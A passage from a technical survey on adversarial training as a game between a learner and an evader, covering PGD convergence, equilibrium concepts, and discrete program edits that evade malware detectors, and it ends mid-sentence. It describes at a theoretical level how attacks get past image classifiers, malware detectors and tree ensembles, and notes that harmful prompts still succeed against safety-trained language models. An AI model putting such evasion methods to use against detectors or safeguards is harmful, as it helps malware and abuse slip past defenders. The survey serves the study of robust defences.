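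The restart experiments provide the best evidence that the loss PGD misses is small. In each run the loss levelled off after a few steps. On the line between two of the maxima found, the loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, so the maxima were separate. Even there, the loss was well above the loss at a random point. But these experiments covered only a few images, and every run used the same method, so they could all have missed the same higher maxima.

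#### The FOSC measure

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to check an individual attack without knowing the true maximum. Their First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) measures how much the evader could still gain if the loss were linear around its current attack. For an alteration $\delta$ with a limit of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, it is

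$$\max_{\delta'\in S}\,(\delta'-\delta)^\top\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_1-\delta^\top\nabla_xL,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The measure is never negative. It is zero if the gradient vanishes or if every coordinate with a non-zero slope has already reached the limit in the direction that raises the loss.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR10 and divided the PGD attacks on test images into 20 groups by FOSC value. Attacks with lower values caused more errors and had higher losses on average. Among networks trained with different PGD step sizes, the most robust had FOSC values closer to zero, although the distributions of training losses were almost the same.

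But the measure doesn't supply the $\eta$ that the convergence theorem needs. If the loss were concave in the input, the FOSC value would be an upper bound on how far the attack's loss falls below the maximum. Without concavity, an attack can have a value of zero and still be poor. Suppose the loss is $\delta^2-\delta/2$ for $\delta$ between −1 and 1. At $\delta=1$ the FOSC value is zero and the loss is 0.5, but the loss at $\delta=-1$ is 1.5. The value is also zero at $\delta=1/4$, where the loss is at its minimum. PGD would normally move away from that minimum, but it could stop at $\delta=1$.

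By their measure, attacks converged well early in training and less well later. FOSC values were significantly lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues then replaced PGD with a one-step attack for the first 20 epochs. This improved final robustness and raised the share of later attacks with a FOSC between 0 and 0.1 from less than 30% to more than 35%, though most later attacks still had values above 0.1.

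Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a method that stops each attack once its FOSC value falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero as training proceeds. The theorem of Jin and colleagues allows weak attacks at the start, because one can apply it from the point where the attacks become accurate, but it doesn't explain why they should improve the result. Wang and colleagues suggest that without them, the network overfits to strong attacks at the start.

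#### Stronger attacks

Later attacks found errors that standard PGD missed. In their attack, GAMA, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues add to the usual loss a term that depends on the network's output on the clean image. They use this term to find better gradient directions and report that it makes both attacks and adversarial training more effective. AutoAttack and BETA, which search differently, gave nearly the same results on the nine robust networks in the earlier comparison.

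An attack that causes more errors does not always reach a higher cross-entropy, as the example with three classes showed. These comparisons therefore measure how many errors PGD missed, while the convergence theorem depends on how much loss it missed. Running the stronger attacks on the training loss itself and comparing their average loss with PGD's would give a lower bound on $\eta$. An upper bound requires a proof that no permitted alteration has a higher loss, which running more attacks cannot provide.

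## Whether adversarial training settles at an equilibrium

Even a learner who always trains against exact worst-case attacks may never settle on a classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier. In each round, the evader finds the worst alteration for the current classifier, and the learner then retrains fully on the altered inputs. The game has a Nash equilibrium, but under certain conditions these alternating best responses never converge to it.

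### Why full retraining can cycle

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 on positive inputs and −0.1 on negative ones, and the evader may change it by up to 0.3. Balcan and colleagues call such a feature non-robust because the evader's budget is at least as large as the feature's mean. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the evader lowers it by 0.3 on positive inputs and raises it by 0.3 on negative ones. The mean on positive inputs becomes −0.2, so the learner retrains and gives the feature a negative weight. The evader then pushes the other way, which moves the mean on positive inputs to 0.4, and the learner returns to a positive weight.

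Suppose every input equals the mean for its class. The learner minimizes the hinge loss $\max(0,1-ywx)$ plus a penalty of $0.1w^2$. If the attack moves the mean on positive inputs to $m$, the learner's best weight in this example is $5m$.

| Round | Mean after attack | Retrained weight | Loss on this attack | Loss after the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −0.2 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| **2** | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
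| **3** | −0.2 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Each retrained classifier gets every input right until the evader responds, and then gets every input wrong. A classifier that ignored the feature would have a loss of 1 whatever the evader did.

At equilibrium, the learner ignores the feature, and the evader lowers it by only 0.1 on positive inputs and raises it by 0.1 on negative ones. The feature's mean is then zero in both classes, so the learner's best weight is zero. The evader cannot gain by changing its attack, because changing a feature with zero weight does not affect the loss.

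This equilibrium depends on the evader making a move that gains it nothing, as does the pure equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues found when attacks carry no penalty. The usual formula for the worst attack on a linear classifier, $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, leaves the feature unchanged when its weight is zero. The mean then stays at 0.1, the learner retrains to a weight of 0.5, and the cycle starts again. Alternating best responses can therefore leave the equilibrium even if the learner starts with the right classifier.

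#### The non-convergence theorem

Balcan and colleagues allow any number of features, but assume that each feature's mean on negative inputs is minus its mean on positive ones and that the features are independent given the label. The learner uses the hinge loss with the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. Under these assumptions, a pure Nash equilibrium always exists, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to all non-robust features.

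Their non-convergence theorem needs a more specific distribution. One robust feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. The other features are weak clues with positive means $\mu_j$, and the evader's budget is more than twice each of these means. Let $\|\mu\|^2$ be the sum of the $\mu_j^2$, and let $\sigma\ge1$ be an upper bound on the features' standard deviations. The weights never converge if

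$$p<1-\frac{\sigma}{2\|\mu\|}-\frac{\lambda}{4\|\mu\|^2}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}.$$

With very many weak features, the two middle terms vanish and the condition becomes $\lambda>\sigma^2/\big(2(1-p)^2\big)$. For $p=0.7$ and $\sigma=1$, $\lambda$ must exceed about 5.6. The theorem therefore applies only with many weak features, an unreliable strong feature and heavy regularization.

The proof starts from the sign changes. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and vice versa. Successive weight vectors therefore differ by at least the length of their non-robust part. The condition on $p$ guarantees that the non-robust features have at least a fixed share of the total weight. Since the total weight stays above a positive constant, the distance between successive weight vectors cannot shrink to zero.

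In one experiment, Balcan and colleagues used 2,000 weak features with means of 0.01, a budget of 0.02 and a strong feature with $p=0.7$. Adversarial training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Minimizing the robust loss directly gave 70% on both, which is how often the strong feature is right. The experiment used $\lambda=0.01$, which makes the right-hand side of the condition negative, even in the theorem's sharper form, so the result is evidence that the failure can also occur outside the theorem's conditions.

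They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using attacks that took five gradient steps and changed each pixel by up to 64/255. After ten rounds, its accuracy under attack was about 20%, compared with about 80% for direct minimization. The weights kept fluctuating, moving almost three times as far per round as with direct minimization.

### One gradient step per attack

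Standard adversarial training takes only one gradient step before it computes a new attack. When Balcan and colleagues trained this way on the digits, accuracy under attack was about the same as with direct minimization. It was 10 percentage points lower with two steps per attack and almost 20 lower with three.

Danskin's theorem explains the result for one step, which the paper describes as surprising. If the learner uses a fresh exact attack for every step, the gradient on the attacked inputs is a subgradient of the robust loss, so the two methods take essentially the same steps. If the learner takes further steps on the same attack, it adapts to alterations that are no longer the worst ones.

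In the single-feature example, a learner that starts from a weight of 2 with a step size of 0.1 moves towards zero and then stays between about −0.02 and 0.04. Each step lowers the weight by about 0.02 when it is slightly positive and raises it by about 0.04 when it is slightly negative. The evader therefore moves the mean to −0.2 about two thirds of the time and to 0.4 the rest. These attacks average out to a mean of zero, as in the equilibrium attack. The classifier approaches its equilibrium strategy as the steps get smaller, but the attack continues to switch between the two means.

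*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves rates of convergence for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. It assumes that some linear classifier separates the training data with margin $\gamma$, meaning every input lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, and that the evader may move each input by a distance $\varepsilon<\gamma$. After $t$ steps, the robust loss is at most of order $(\ln t)^2/t$. General results for convex losses with kinks guarantee only a rate of order $1/\sqrt t$, but here the only kink is at zero weights, and training soon moves away from it.

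A simpler method, based on the classical perceptron algorithm, gives a concrete bound. It updates the weights only when the evader can make the classifier err on the current input. If every input has length at most 1, it makes at most

$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

updates before the classifier resists every permitted attack on the training data. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, that is 25 updates. Charles and colleagues also show that ordinary gradient descent on clean data can need exponentially many steps to reach the same margin.

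The synthetic data of Balcan and colleagues fall outside these theorems because the evader's budget is so large that no linear classifier can withstand attacks on most samples. The robust loss is still convex, however, so subgradient descent with small enough steps brings it arbitrarily close to its minimum. Their non-convergence theorem therefore applies to full retraining on the latest attack, not to standard adversarial training of a linear classifier.

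### Defenders who retrain fully

Full retraining better models defenders who release a detector, wait for attacks and then build a new version. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues and the malware detectors trained on MalGuise programs go through one such round. Language-model training can involve many rounds, as in the alternating scheme of Wen and colleagues, though the players do not necessarily reach exact best responses.

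A learner can avoid the cycle by keeping past attacks in its training data. In the single-feature game, a learner that retrains on all past attacks equally responds to their average. Its first three weights are −1, 0.5 and 0, and later weights approach zero because each new attack is a smaller share of the total. This process resembles fictitious play in game theory, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves.

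Keeping old attacks does not help if the learner chooses carelessly among the classifiers that fit them. Charles and colleagues study a learner who keeps every attack and may pick any linear classifier that separates the whole collection. Even with two original training inputs, the learner's margin may still be very small after a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. This can happen because high-dimensional spaces have many nearly orthogonal directions, and each attack rules out only classifiers close to the one it targets. A learner who always picked the separator with the largest margin would have a margin of at least $\gamma-\varepsilon$ from the start.

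### Convergence theorems for neural networks

For networks, the robust loss is not convex in the weights, so the argument for linear classifiers does not carry over directly. Researchers have recovered it for very wide networks, which are almost linear in their weights near a random starting point. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treat each attack as a new loss function that an opponent hands to the learner. Online learning theory then guarantees that gradient steps do almost as well on average as any fixed weights $\theta^*$ near the start would have done against the same attacks. With $\delta_t$ for the attack in round $t$, this gives

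$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(\theta_t,\delta_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(\theta^*,\delta_t)+\eta\ \le\ \rho(\theta^*)+\eta.$$

The second inequality holds because no attack can raise the loss at $\theta^*$ above its value under the worst attack. So if the network can resist all permitted attacks with weights near their initial values, training reaches a low loss under the attacks it uses.

The table compares this result with two later ones. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) uses the same approach but needs far less width to reach a loss near zero. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) uses a different argument that works for any width.

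| Work | Network | Data | Training attack | What training achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gao, Cai and colleagues** | Very wide; ReLU if deep, smooth units if two-layer | Inputs with different labels cannot be made identical | Any | Loss under the training attack close to the lowest robust loss near the start |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Very wide, two-layer, ReLU | All training inputs well separated | Any | Loss under the training attack near zero |
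| **Mianjy and Arora** | Any width, two-layer, leaky ReLU | Linearly separable, with margin above the budget | PGD with a modified loss | Few new inputs on which any attack causes a confident error |

All three start from random weights and leave the last layer fixed. For deep networks, Gao, Cai and colleagues also have to project the weights back to a small region around the start after each step, which ordinary training does not do. The width they require grows at least as fast as $H^{16}/\eta^7$ for $H$ hidden layers. With $H=2$ and $\eta=0.1$, this is about 650 billion units per layer, ignoring constants. It is even harder to show that weights near the start can resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier proof of this needs a width exponential in the number of input coordinates $d$.

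Zhang and colleagues reduce the bound to a polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\eta)^{1/\gamma}$ for $n$ training inputs. Here $\gamma=s(s-2\varepsilon)$, where $s$ is the distance between the two closest training inputs after scaling all inputs to length 1. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the exponent $1/\gamma$ is about 0.8 for $s=1.2$ but about 17 for $s=0.3$, so a few similar inputs can make the bound enormous. The learner can leave such inputs out of the guarantee and count them as errors.

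Mianjy and Arora assume much simpler data, which a linear classifier could classify, but they also analyse the attack itself. Let $z$ be the network's score times the correct label, so that $z$ is negative when the network errs. Their evader maximizes $-\log(1+e^z)$ instead of the cross-entropy $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Both functions fall as $z$ rises, so the same alteration of the input maximizes both. But the cross-entropy is almost flat when $z$ is large and positive. At $z=5$, the size of its slope is 0.007, compared with 0.993 for the modified loss. Plain gradient steps on the modified loss therefore make progress where steps on the cross-entropy would stall.

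Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD finds a sufficiently good attack whenever some alteration of the input causes a confident enough error. They then bound the robust error on new data. For example, in the special case of a linear network with inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.5 and a budget of 0.25, about 1.3 million training steps with suitable settings are enough for an expected robust error of at most 10%.

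#### Low loss and equilibrium

None of the three papers proves convergence to an equilibrium, but a low enough robust loss implies an approximate one. If the loss is never negative and the robust loss is at most $\eta$, then every permitted attack gives a payoff between 0 and $\eta$. Neither player can gain more than $\eta$ by changing strategy alone, so the network and any permitted attack form an approximate Nash equilibrium on the training sample.

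This argument requires a bound on the robust loss, but the theorems for very wide networks bound only the loss under the attack used in training. Gao, Cai and colleagues allow any training attack, including one that leaves the inputs unchanged. With that attack, their theorem guarantees only a low loss on clean data, and the evader could gain a great deal by changing the inputs.

If the training attacks are exact, the regret argument says something about mixed strategies as well, even when the loss stays well above zero. Comparing the learner with each fixed $\theta$ near the start gives

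$$\max_\delta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(\theta_t,\delta)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\rho(\theta_t)\ \le\ \min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(\theta,\delta_t)+\eta.$$

Suppose the learner draws one of its past networks at random and the evader draws one of its past attacks. By these inequalities, neither can gain more than $\eta$ by switching strategies, as long as the learner's weights stay near their initial values, so the training history is an approximate mixed equilibrium. This matches the single-feature game, where the flipping attacks averaged out to the equilibrium attack. A learner that deploys only its last network doesn't play this mixture.

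### Evidence from trained networks

#### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a one-step attack takes little compute, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses almost all its accuracy under stronger attacks while staying accurate under the training attack. The wide CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack ended in this state.

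A small game reproduces the pattern. The learner picks $c$ and the evader picks $\delta$, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$(1-c)\,\delta+8c\,\delta(1-\delta).$$

The slope at $\delta=0$ is always positive, so a one-step attack from there with the full budget jumps to $\delta=1$, where the loss is $1-c$. As the learner raises $c$ in response, the loss under this attack falls steadily from 1 to 0. The robust loss also falls at first, from 1 to 0.875 at $c=1/7$. It then rises to 2 at $c=1$, where the worst alteration is $\delta=1/2$, which the attack jumps past.

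Training stops at $c=1$ because the learner's loss under the training attack is zero there. This is not even a local equilibrium, since the evader can raise the loss from 0 to 0.72 by moving from $\delta=1$ to $\delta=0.9$. Training can therefore stop at a point far from any equilibrium of the game. That point can still satisfy the guarantee of Gao, Cai and colleagues, which covers only the training attack.

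#### Cycling

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, as it does for the payoff $xy$. With very small steps, the players' average position over each full circle in this game is the equilibrium. As Balcan and colleagues note, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in 2018 that cycling also occurs under follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of methods that guarantee low regret.

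These cycles need an evader who reacts slowly. Suppose the loss is $xy$, the learner chooses $x$, and the evader chooses $y$ between −1 and 1. An evader who finds the exact worst attack in every round switches to the other end of the range as soon as $x$ changes sign. If the learner takes steps of size $\alpha$, $x$ then moves towards zero and stays within $\alpha$ of it. PGD computes each attack afresh, so it resembles this evader more closely than the one in GDA. Cycling under GDA is therefore weak evidence that the weights cycle in adversarial training, although the attacks may still switch back and forth.

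#### How much each player could gain

To test directly for a Nash equilibrium, one would measure how much each player could gain by changing its strategy alone:

$$g_L=f(\theta,\delta)-\min_{\theta'}f(\theta',\delta),\qquad g_E=\max_{\delta'}f(\theta,\delta')-f(\theta,\delta).$$

Retraining the network on fixed attacked inputs gives a lower bound on the learner's gain $g_L$, and running a stronger attack gives one on the evader's gain $g_E$. If the loss is never negative, the learner's gain cannot exceed its current loss. This upper bound is useful for wide networks, since Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training in practice reaches a low loss on attacked training data.

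In the tests by Mądry and colleagues, the errors that the training attack missed roughly measure the evader's gain. But they do not show how far training was from an equilibrium of its own game, because they are errors on test images, while training minimizes cross-entropy on the training set.

The learner's measured gain also depends on which attack is used to compute it. In the single-feature game with small steps, the weight is close to zero and the loss is close to 1. By retraining, the learner could lower its loss to 0.9 against the attack that moves the mean to −0.2, or to 0.6 against the one that moves it to 0.4. A test based on the latest attack would therefore reject a Nash equilibrium even though the classifier minimizes the robust loss, while a test based on the average attack would accept it.

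*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) trains a classifier and an attack network against each other "until convergence or Nash-equilibrium is reached". Its classification experiments use two-dimensional data and visually compare the learned attacks with the theoretically best ones. This informally tests whether the attack network could improve, but not whether the classifier could.

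Training usually ends with very small steps, so weights that have stopped moving are also weak evidence of an equilibrium. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes robust overfitting to non-robust features that the network falsely memorizes after the learner reduces its step size. If that is right, a network whose robustness levelled off before the reduction had not reached a stable solution.

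### Which equilibria the evidence supports

Catastrophic overfitting is evidence against training with weak attacks settling at any equilibrium in which the evader responds well. For training with strong attacks, the evidence varies by equilibrium concept.

| Equilibrium | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Pure Nash** | Contradicted for full retraining in the linear game. With single steps the linear classifier converges, but the attack need not. Largely untested for ordinary networks. |
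| **Mixed Nash** | Supported for the training history of linear classifiers and very wide networks, if attacks are exact. Untested for ordinary networks. |
| **Local Nash** | Untested in adversarial training. The GAN experiments of Berard and colleagues contradict it for GANs. |
| **Stackelberg** | Supported for linear classifiers, and for very wide networks if attacks are exact. Untested for ordinary networks, whose lowest robust loss is unknown. |
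| **Local minimax** | Untested in adversarial training. The GAN experiments of Fiez and colleagues are consistent with it. |
| **Separate payoffs** | Untested for image classifiers. Contradicted for language models, which remain unsafe on some prompts. |
| **Greedy, smoothed local and Φ-equilibria** | Proved for algorithms designed to reach them. Untested for training with PGD. |

For image classifiers with separate payoffs, Robey and colleagues compare accuracy under attack, which could improve whether or not training reaches an equilibrium. The language-model studies come closer to testing for an equilibrium because their theory predicts a specific outcome. In Liu and colleagues' equilibrium, no harmful prompt succeeds. Many still succeeded after training, so the evader could have gained by switching to them.

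## Evaders who choose among discrete edits

An evader who edits programs must choose among separate alternatives, such as whether or not to include a call to a given system function, whereas an attack on an image can change each pixel by a tiny amount. Many of the results so far rely on small steps or on convex perturbation sets, neither of which is available to an evader who edits programs.

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, describe each Windows program by 22,761 yes/no features. Each feature records whether the program contains a particular API call, which is a request for a service from the operating system. The evader may add features but never remove them, because removing a call could break the program's malicious function. For a program with features $x$, the evader can therefore reach the vectors

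$$S(x)=\{\bar x\in\{0,1\}^m:\ \bar x_j\ge x_j\ \text{for every } j\}.$$

If the program already has $k$ of the $m$ features, this set contains $2^{m-k}$ vectors. With three features, for example, a program at $(1,0,0)$ can reach four vectors, including its own, and one at $(0,1,1)$ can reach two. People who write harmless programs have no reason to disguise them, so the learner takes the worst case only over malicious inputs.

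### Edits to features and edits to programs

A list of features is useful to the evader only if some working program produces it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the features of a program $z$ as $\varphi(z)$ and let the evader change $z$ instead of $\varphi(z)$. The changes must meet four constraints: the evader must be able to make them automatically, the program must keep its function, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

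These constraints make it impossible to write down the exact perturbation set. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both programs must pass. Checking plausibility may require human judgment.

An edit can also change more features than the evader intended, because new code may need supporting code to work. If the evader aims for a change $\delta$, the edited program has features $x+\delta+\eta$, where $\eta$ contains the side effects. These side effects can help or hurt the evader, and the same addition can produce different ones in different programs.

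Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the program can succeed only if some permitted change to its features would also succeed. They also prove that the converse holds if the evader can produce every permitted feature change with a valid edit. This condition is realistic for images, where an evader can set each pixel independently, but usually not for software.

The first theorem lets the learner use the robust loss over features as an upper bound on the loss from real programs, if the permitted feature changes include everything a real edit can produce. The bound fails if the feature model omits some of those changes. A model that allows only additions may omit some, since real edits can also remove or rewrite code. A limit on the number of changed features may also exclude some, because the limit need not correspond to anything that stops a program from working. Pierazzi and colleagues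 evaded both a standard Android detector and a hardened version designed to force the evader to change more features.

### What discreteness breaks

The midpoint between two yes/no vectors generally isn't a yes/no vector, so the evader's strategy set is not convex. The game may therefore have no pure equilibrium even with a linear classifier, although one always exists for linear classifiers under the mild conditions given earlier if the perturbation set is compact and convex.

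When the evader chooses among discrete edits, the game may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose a malicious program needs one of two interchangeable features, a or b. The learner picks $t$ between −1 and 1, and the program's score is $t$ with feature a and $-t$ with feature b. The learner's loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for a score $s$, and the evader picks the feature that gives the lower score. If $t$ is positive, the evader uses b, and the learner would then do better with a negative $t$. The case of negative $t$ is symmetric. At $t=0$ the evader is indifferent, but the learner would gain by moving $t$ away from zero, whichever feature the program has.

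If the sample contains two identical copies of the program, however, the evader can apply edit a to one and edit b to the other. The learner's best response is then $t=0$, and the evader cannot gain by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium. A large sample of similar programs can therefore reduce the effect of discreteness, because the evader can split the programs between edits instead of randomizing.

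Local equilibrium concepts also lose much of their meaning when edits are discrete. Any two different yes/no vectors are at least a distance of 1 apart, so an evader limited to smaller moves cannot change its edit. Every edit is then a local best response, however weak it is. A local Nash equilibrium or local minimax point requires only that the learner cannot gain by slightly changing its weights against that fixed edit. A useful local concept would need a different definition of a small change, such as adding a single feature.

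### What discreteness leaves intact

A finite set is compact, and every function on it is continuous. So if the learner's weights lie in a compact set and its loss is continuous in them, the game still has a global minimax point and, by Glicksberg's theorem, a mixed equilibrium.

The mixed equilibrium may still be impractical. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained on 11,400 malicious programs, each with up to $2^{22761}$ possible versions. The earlier sampling bound then requires about 3.2 million networks to guarantee an average classification error within 0.05 of the optimum on every version.

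Danskin's theorem also holds, since it requires only that the set of edits be compact. Al-Dujaili and colleagues repeat the false corollary about descent directions, which can fail when several attacks tie for worst. Such ties arise easily with yes/no features. For example, when a linear classifier gives a feature zero weight, adding the feature leaves the score unchanged but changes the gradient for that weight.

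### Fractional edits

One way to handle discrete edits is to let the evader choose any value between 0 and 1 for each feature. Brückner and colleagues expect this relaxation to make the learner more defensive than is optimal, but less defensive than a worst-case strategy would.

In a zero-sum game the first half of this claim has a simple explanation. The relaxed set contains every real edit, so the relaxed robust loss is never below the real one. Suppose the evader's gain from a single feature is

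$$g(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-0.5).$$

The gain rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.5 at $x=0.5$, then falls back to 0 at $x=1$. The relaxed optimum is therefore 0.5, although both real choices give the evader no gain. The slope for an increase in $x$ from 0 is 1, so extrapolating from it would wrongly predict that adding the feature raises the gain by 1.

Preparing for an impossible edit can increase the real loss. Suppose the learner can replace this detector with one whose loss is 0.2 whatever the evader does. A learner who minimizes the relaxed loss will choose the replacement, because it lowers that loss from 0.5 to 0.2, but the real loss rises from 0 to 0.2.

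The relaxation is harmless if the gain is convex in the features, because a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner. This covers linear classifiers with the logistic loss. With a ReLU network, the gain can peak between the corners, as the example shows.

In a general-sum game, the relaxation can even make the learner less defensive. Suppose adding a feature gives the evader a payoff of 1 and the learner a loss of 1, and not adding it gives both players 0. Adding half the feature would give the evader a payoff of 2 and the learner a loss of only 0.2. A learner who allows fractional edits prepares for a loss of 0.2, but the real evader can't add half the feature, so it adds the whole feature and the learner's loss is 1. Brückner and colleagues study a general-sum game and say that the relaxation "typically" has the effect they describe, so their claim is a rule of thumb.

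Their spam experiments used such a relaxation. In one collection, they recorded the presence or absence of 541,713 words, converted these features into continuous coordinates, and let the evader move each email in that space. At equilibrium with the logistic loss, the evader added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and removed 31.2, though these totals can include fractions of a word. The equilibrium filter significantly outperformed a worst-case filter in 57 comparisons and did significantly worse in 5. However, the worst-case evader could only delete up to 25 words, so the two evaders differed in their allowed edits as well as their objectives. Neither result measures how far the relaxed solution is from the solution of the yes/no game.

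#### Fractions as probabilities

A value of 0.5 can also mean that the evader adds a feature half the time. In the example with the peak, this gives an average gain of 0, because each outcome gives 0. If $g(b)$ is the gain from a yes/no vector $b$, the average gain when the evader adds each feature $j$ independently with probability $q_j$ is

$$G(q)=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^m} g(b)\prod_{j}q_j^{\,b_j}(1-q_j)^{1-b_j}.$$

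This function is linear in each $q_j$ separately, so it has a maximum at a corner, and the relaxation doesn't overstate the evader's maximum gain. But the sum has $2^m$ terms, so with many features the evader would have to estimate it by sampling.

Choosing a separate, independent probability for each feature also fails to restore the convex structure of a full mixed strategy. Suppose the evader gains 1 when it adds both of two features or neither, and 0 when it adds only one. Its expected gain is 1 at $q=(0,0)$ and $q=(1,1)$, but only 0.5 at their midpoint, which violates the quasi-convexity condition of Rota Bulò and colleagues. A full mixed strategy avoids the problem because it can add both features with probability 0.5 and neither otherwise, which keeps the expected gain at 1.

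### Finding the best edit

The learner needs the evader's best edit to compute the robust loss, and finding it can be hard even for a network with one hidden layer. To see why, take a logic puzzle with yes/no variables and clauses such as "a or b or not c". A single ReLU unit can test whether this clause fails:

$$\max\big(0,\,1-a-b-(1-c)\big).$$

The unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one unit per clause, the evader's gain can be defined as minus the sum of the outputs. An evader who starts with no features and can add any of them can then reach a gain of 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, so finding the best edit is too. This is a worst-case result, and a particular detector may be much easier to analyse.

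#### Rounding and bit-wise methods

Al-Dujaili and colleagues compare four approximate methods. Two take gradient steps between 0 and 1 and then round each feature, one with a fixed threshold and the other with a random one. The other two move directly between yes/no vectors and keep the one with the highest loss. At each step, one of these two can switch several features with large derivatives, while the other switches only the feature with the largest derivative. All four methods keep the program's original features.

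They trained one network with each method, taking 50 attack steps per program, and tested every network against every attack. They also included an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "benign" output instead of its loss. The table shows the percentage of malicious test programs that each network missed.

| Training method | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several bits | One bit | Grosse method |
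|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| **Fixed rounding** | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| **Random rounding** | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| **Several bits** | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| **One bit** | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| **Grosse method** | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

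These results date from 2018 and concern features only, since the researchers did not build programs with the altered features. They still show how misleading it can be to test a network only against the attack used to train it. The network trained with one-bit attacks missed only 7.9% of malicious programs under that attack but 99.5% under either rounding attack. Even the most robust network, trained with random rounding, missed 35.0% under the Grosse method, compared with 5.9% under its own training attack, so training had not found the evader's best response. Training with random rounding also raised the false-alarm rate on harmless programs from 8.2% to 11.8%.

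The one-bit method's definition suggests that it is weak because the largest derivative may belong to a feature that the program already has and cannot lose. The method then removes that feature and immediately restores it, so the vector stays the same and every later step repeats the failure. One-bit training produced almost no new feature vectors, which is consistent with this explanation.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues propose counting the distinct malicious vectors seen during training as a measure of expected robustness. Random rounding produced about four times as many as ordinary training, and the resulting network was the most robust. But the measure is imperfect. Training with several bits produced 3.5 times as many vectors as ordinary training and the Grosse method only 1.6 times as many, yet the two networks had almost the same miss rate under their strongest attacks (68.4% and 69.3%).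 The vectors seen in training are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so whether they include the worst edits matters more than how many there are.

Training on real edited programs, such as the MalGuise programs described earlier, avoids feature vectors that no real program could have. But programs made to fool an undefended detector may not be the evader's best responses to the detector the learner then trains on them.

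#### Exact search for tree ensembles

Many detectors combine decision trees, each of which compares features with thresholds until it reaches a leaf with a fixed score. The total score is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. But the attack can be written as an integer program, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each leaf can have a yes/no variable, with constraints that select one leaf per tree and keep the comparisons consistent across trees.

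*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change that alters the prediction of a boosted-tree or random-forest classifier. If that change exceeds the evader's budget, no permitted change can cause an error. An exact solver therefore proves that the evader has not missed a better attack, which repeated gradient attacks cannot do. However, its running time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

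Kantchelian and colleagues also give a faster method that may miss the smallest change that evades the model. On handwritten digits, both kinds of tree ensemble were extremely easy to evade. They then hardened a boosted model by adding evading examples to the training data in every boosting round, and report no loss of predictive accuracy.

#### Greedy selection

If the evader may add at most $k$ features, it can add them one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest immediate gain. This greedy method has a guarantee when the gain $g(A)$ from adding a set of features $A$ is zero for the empty set, never falls as the set grows, and is submodular. Submodularity means diminishing returns: adding a feature to a small set increases the gain at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the small one.

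Let $O$ be the best set of $k$ features and $A_i$ the greedy set after $i$ steps. Adding all of $O$ to $A_i$ would raise the gain to at least $g(O)$. By submodularity, the total increase is at most the sum of what the features of $O$ would each add to $A_i$ alone, and none of them would add more than the greedy choice. Each greedy step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, which gives

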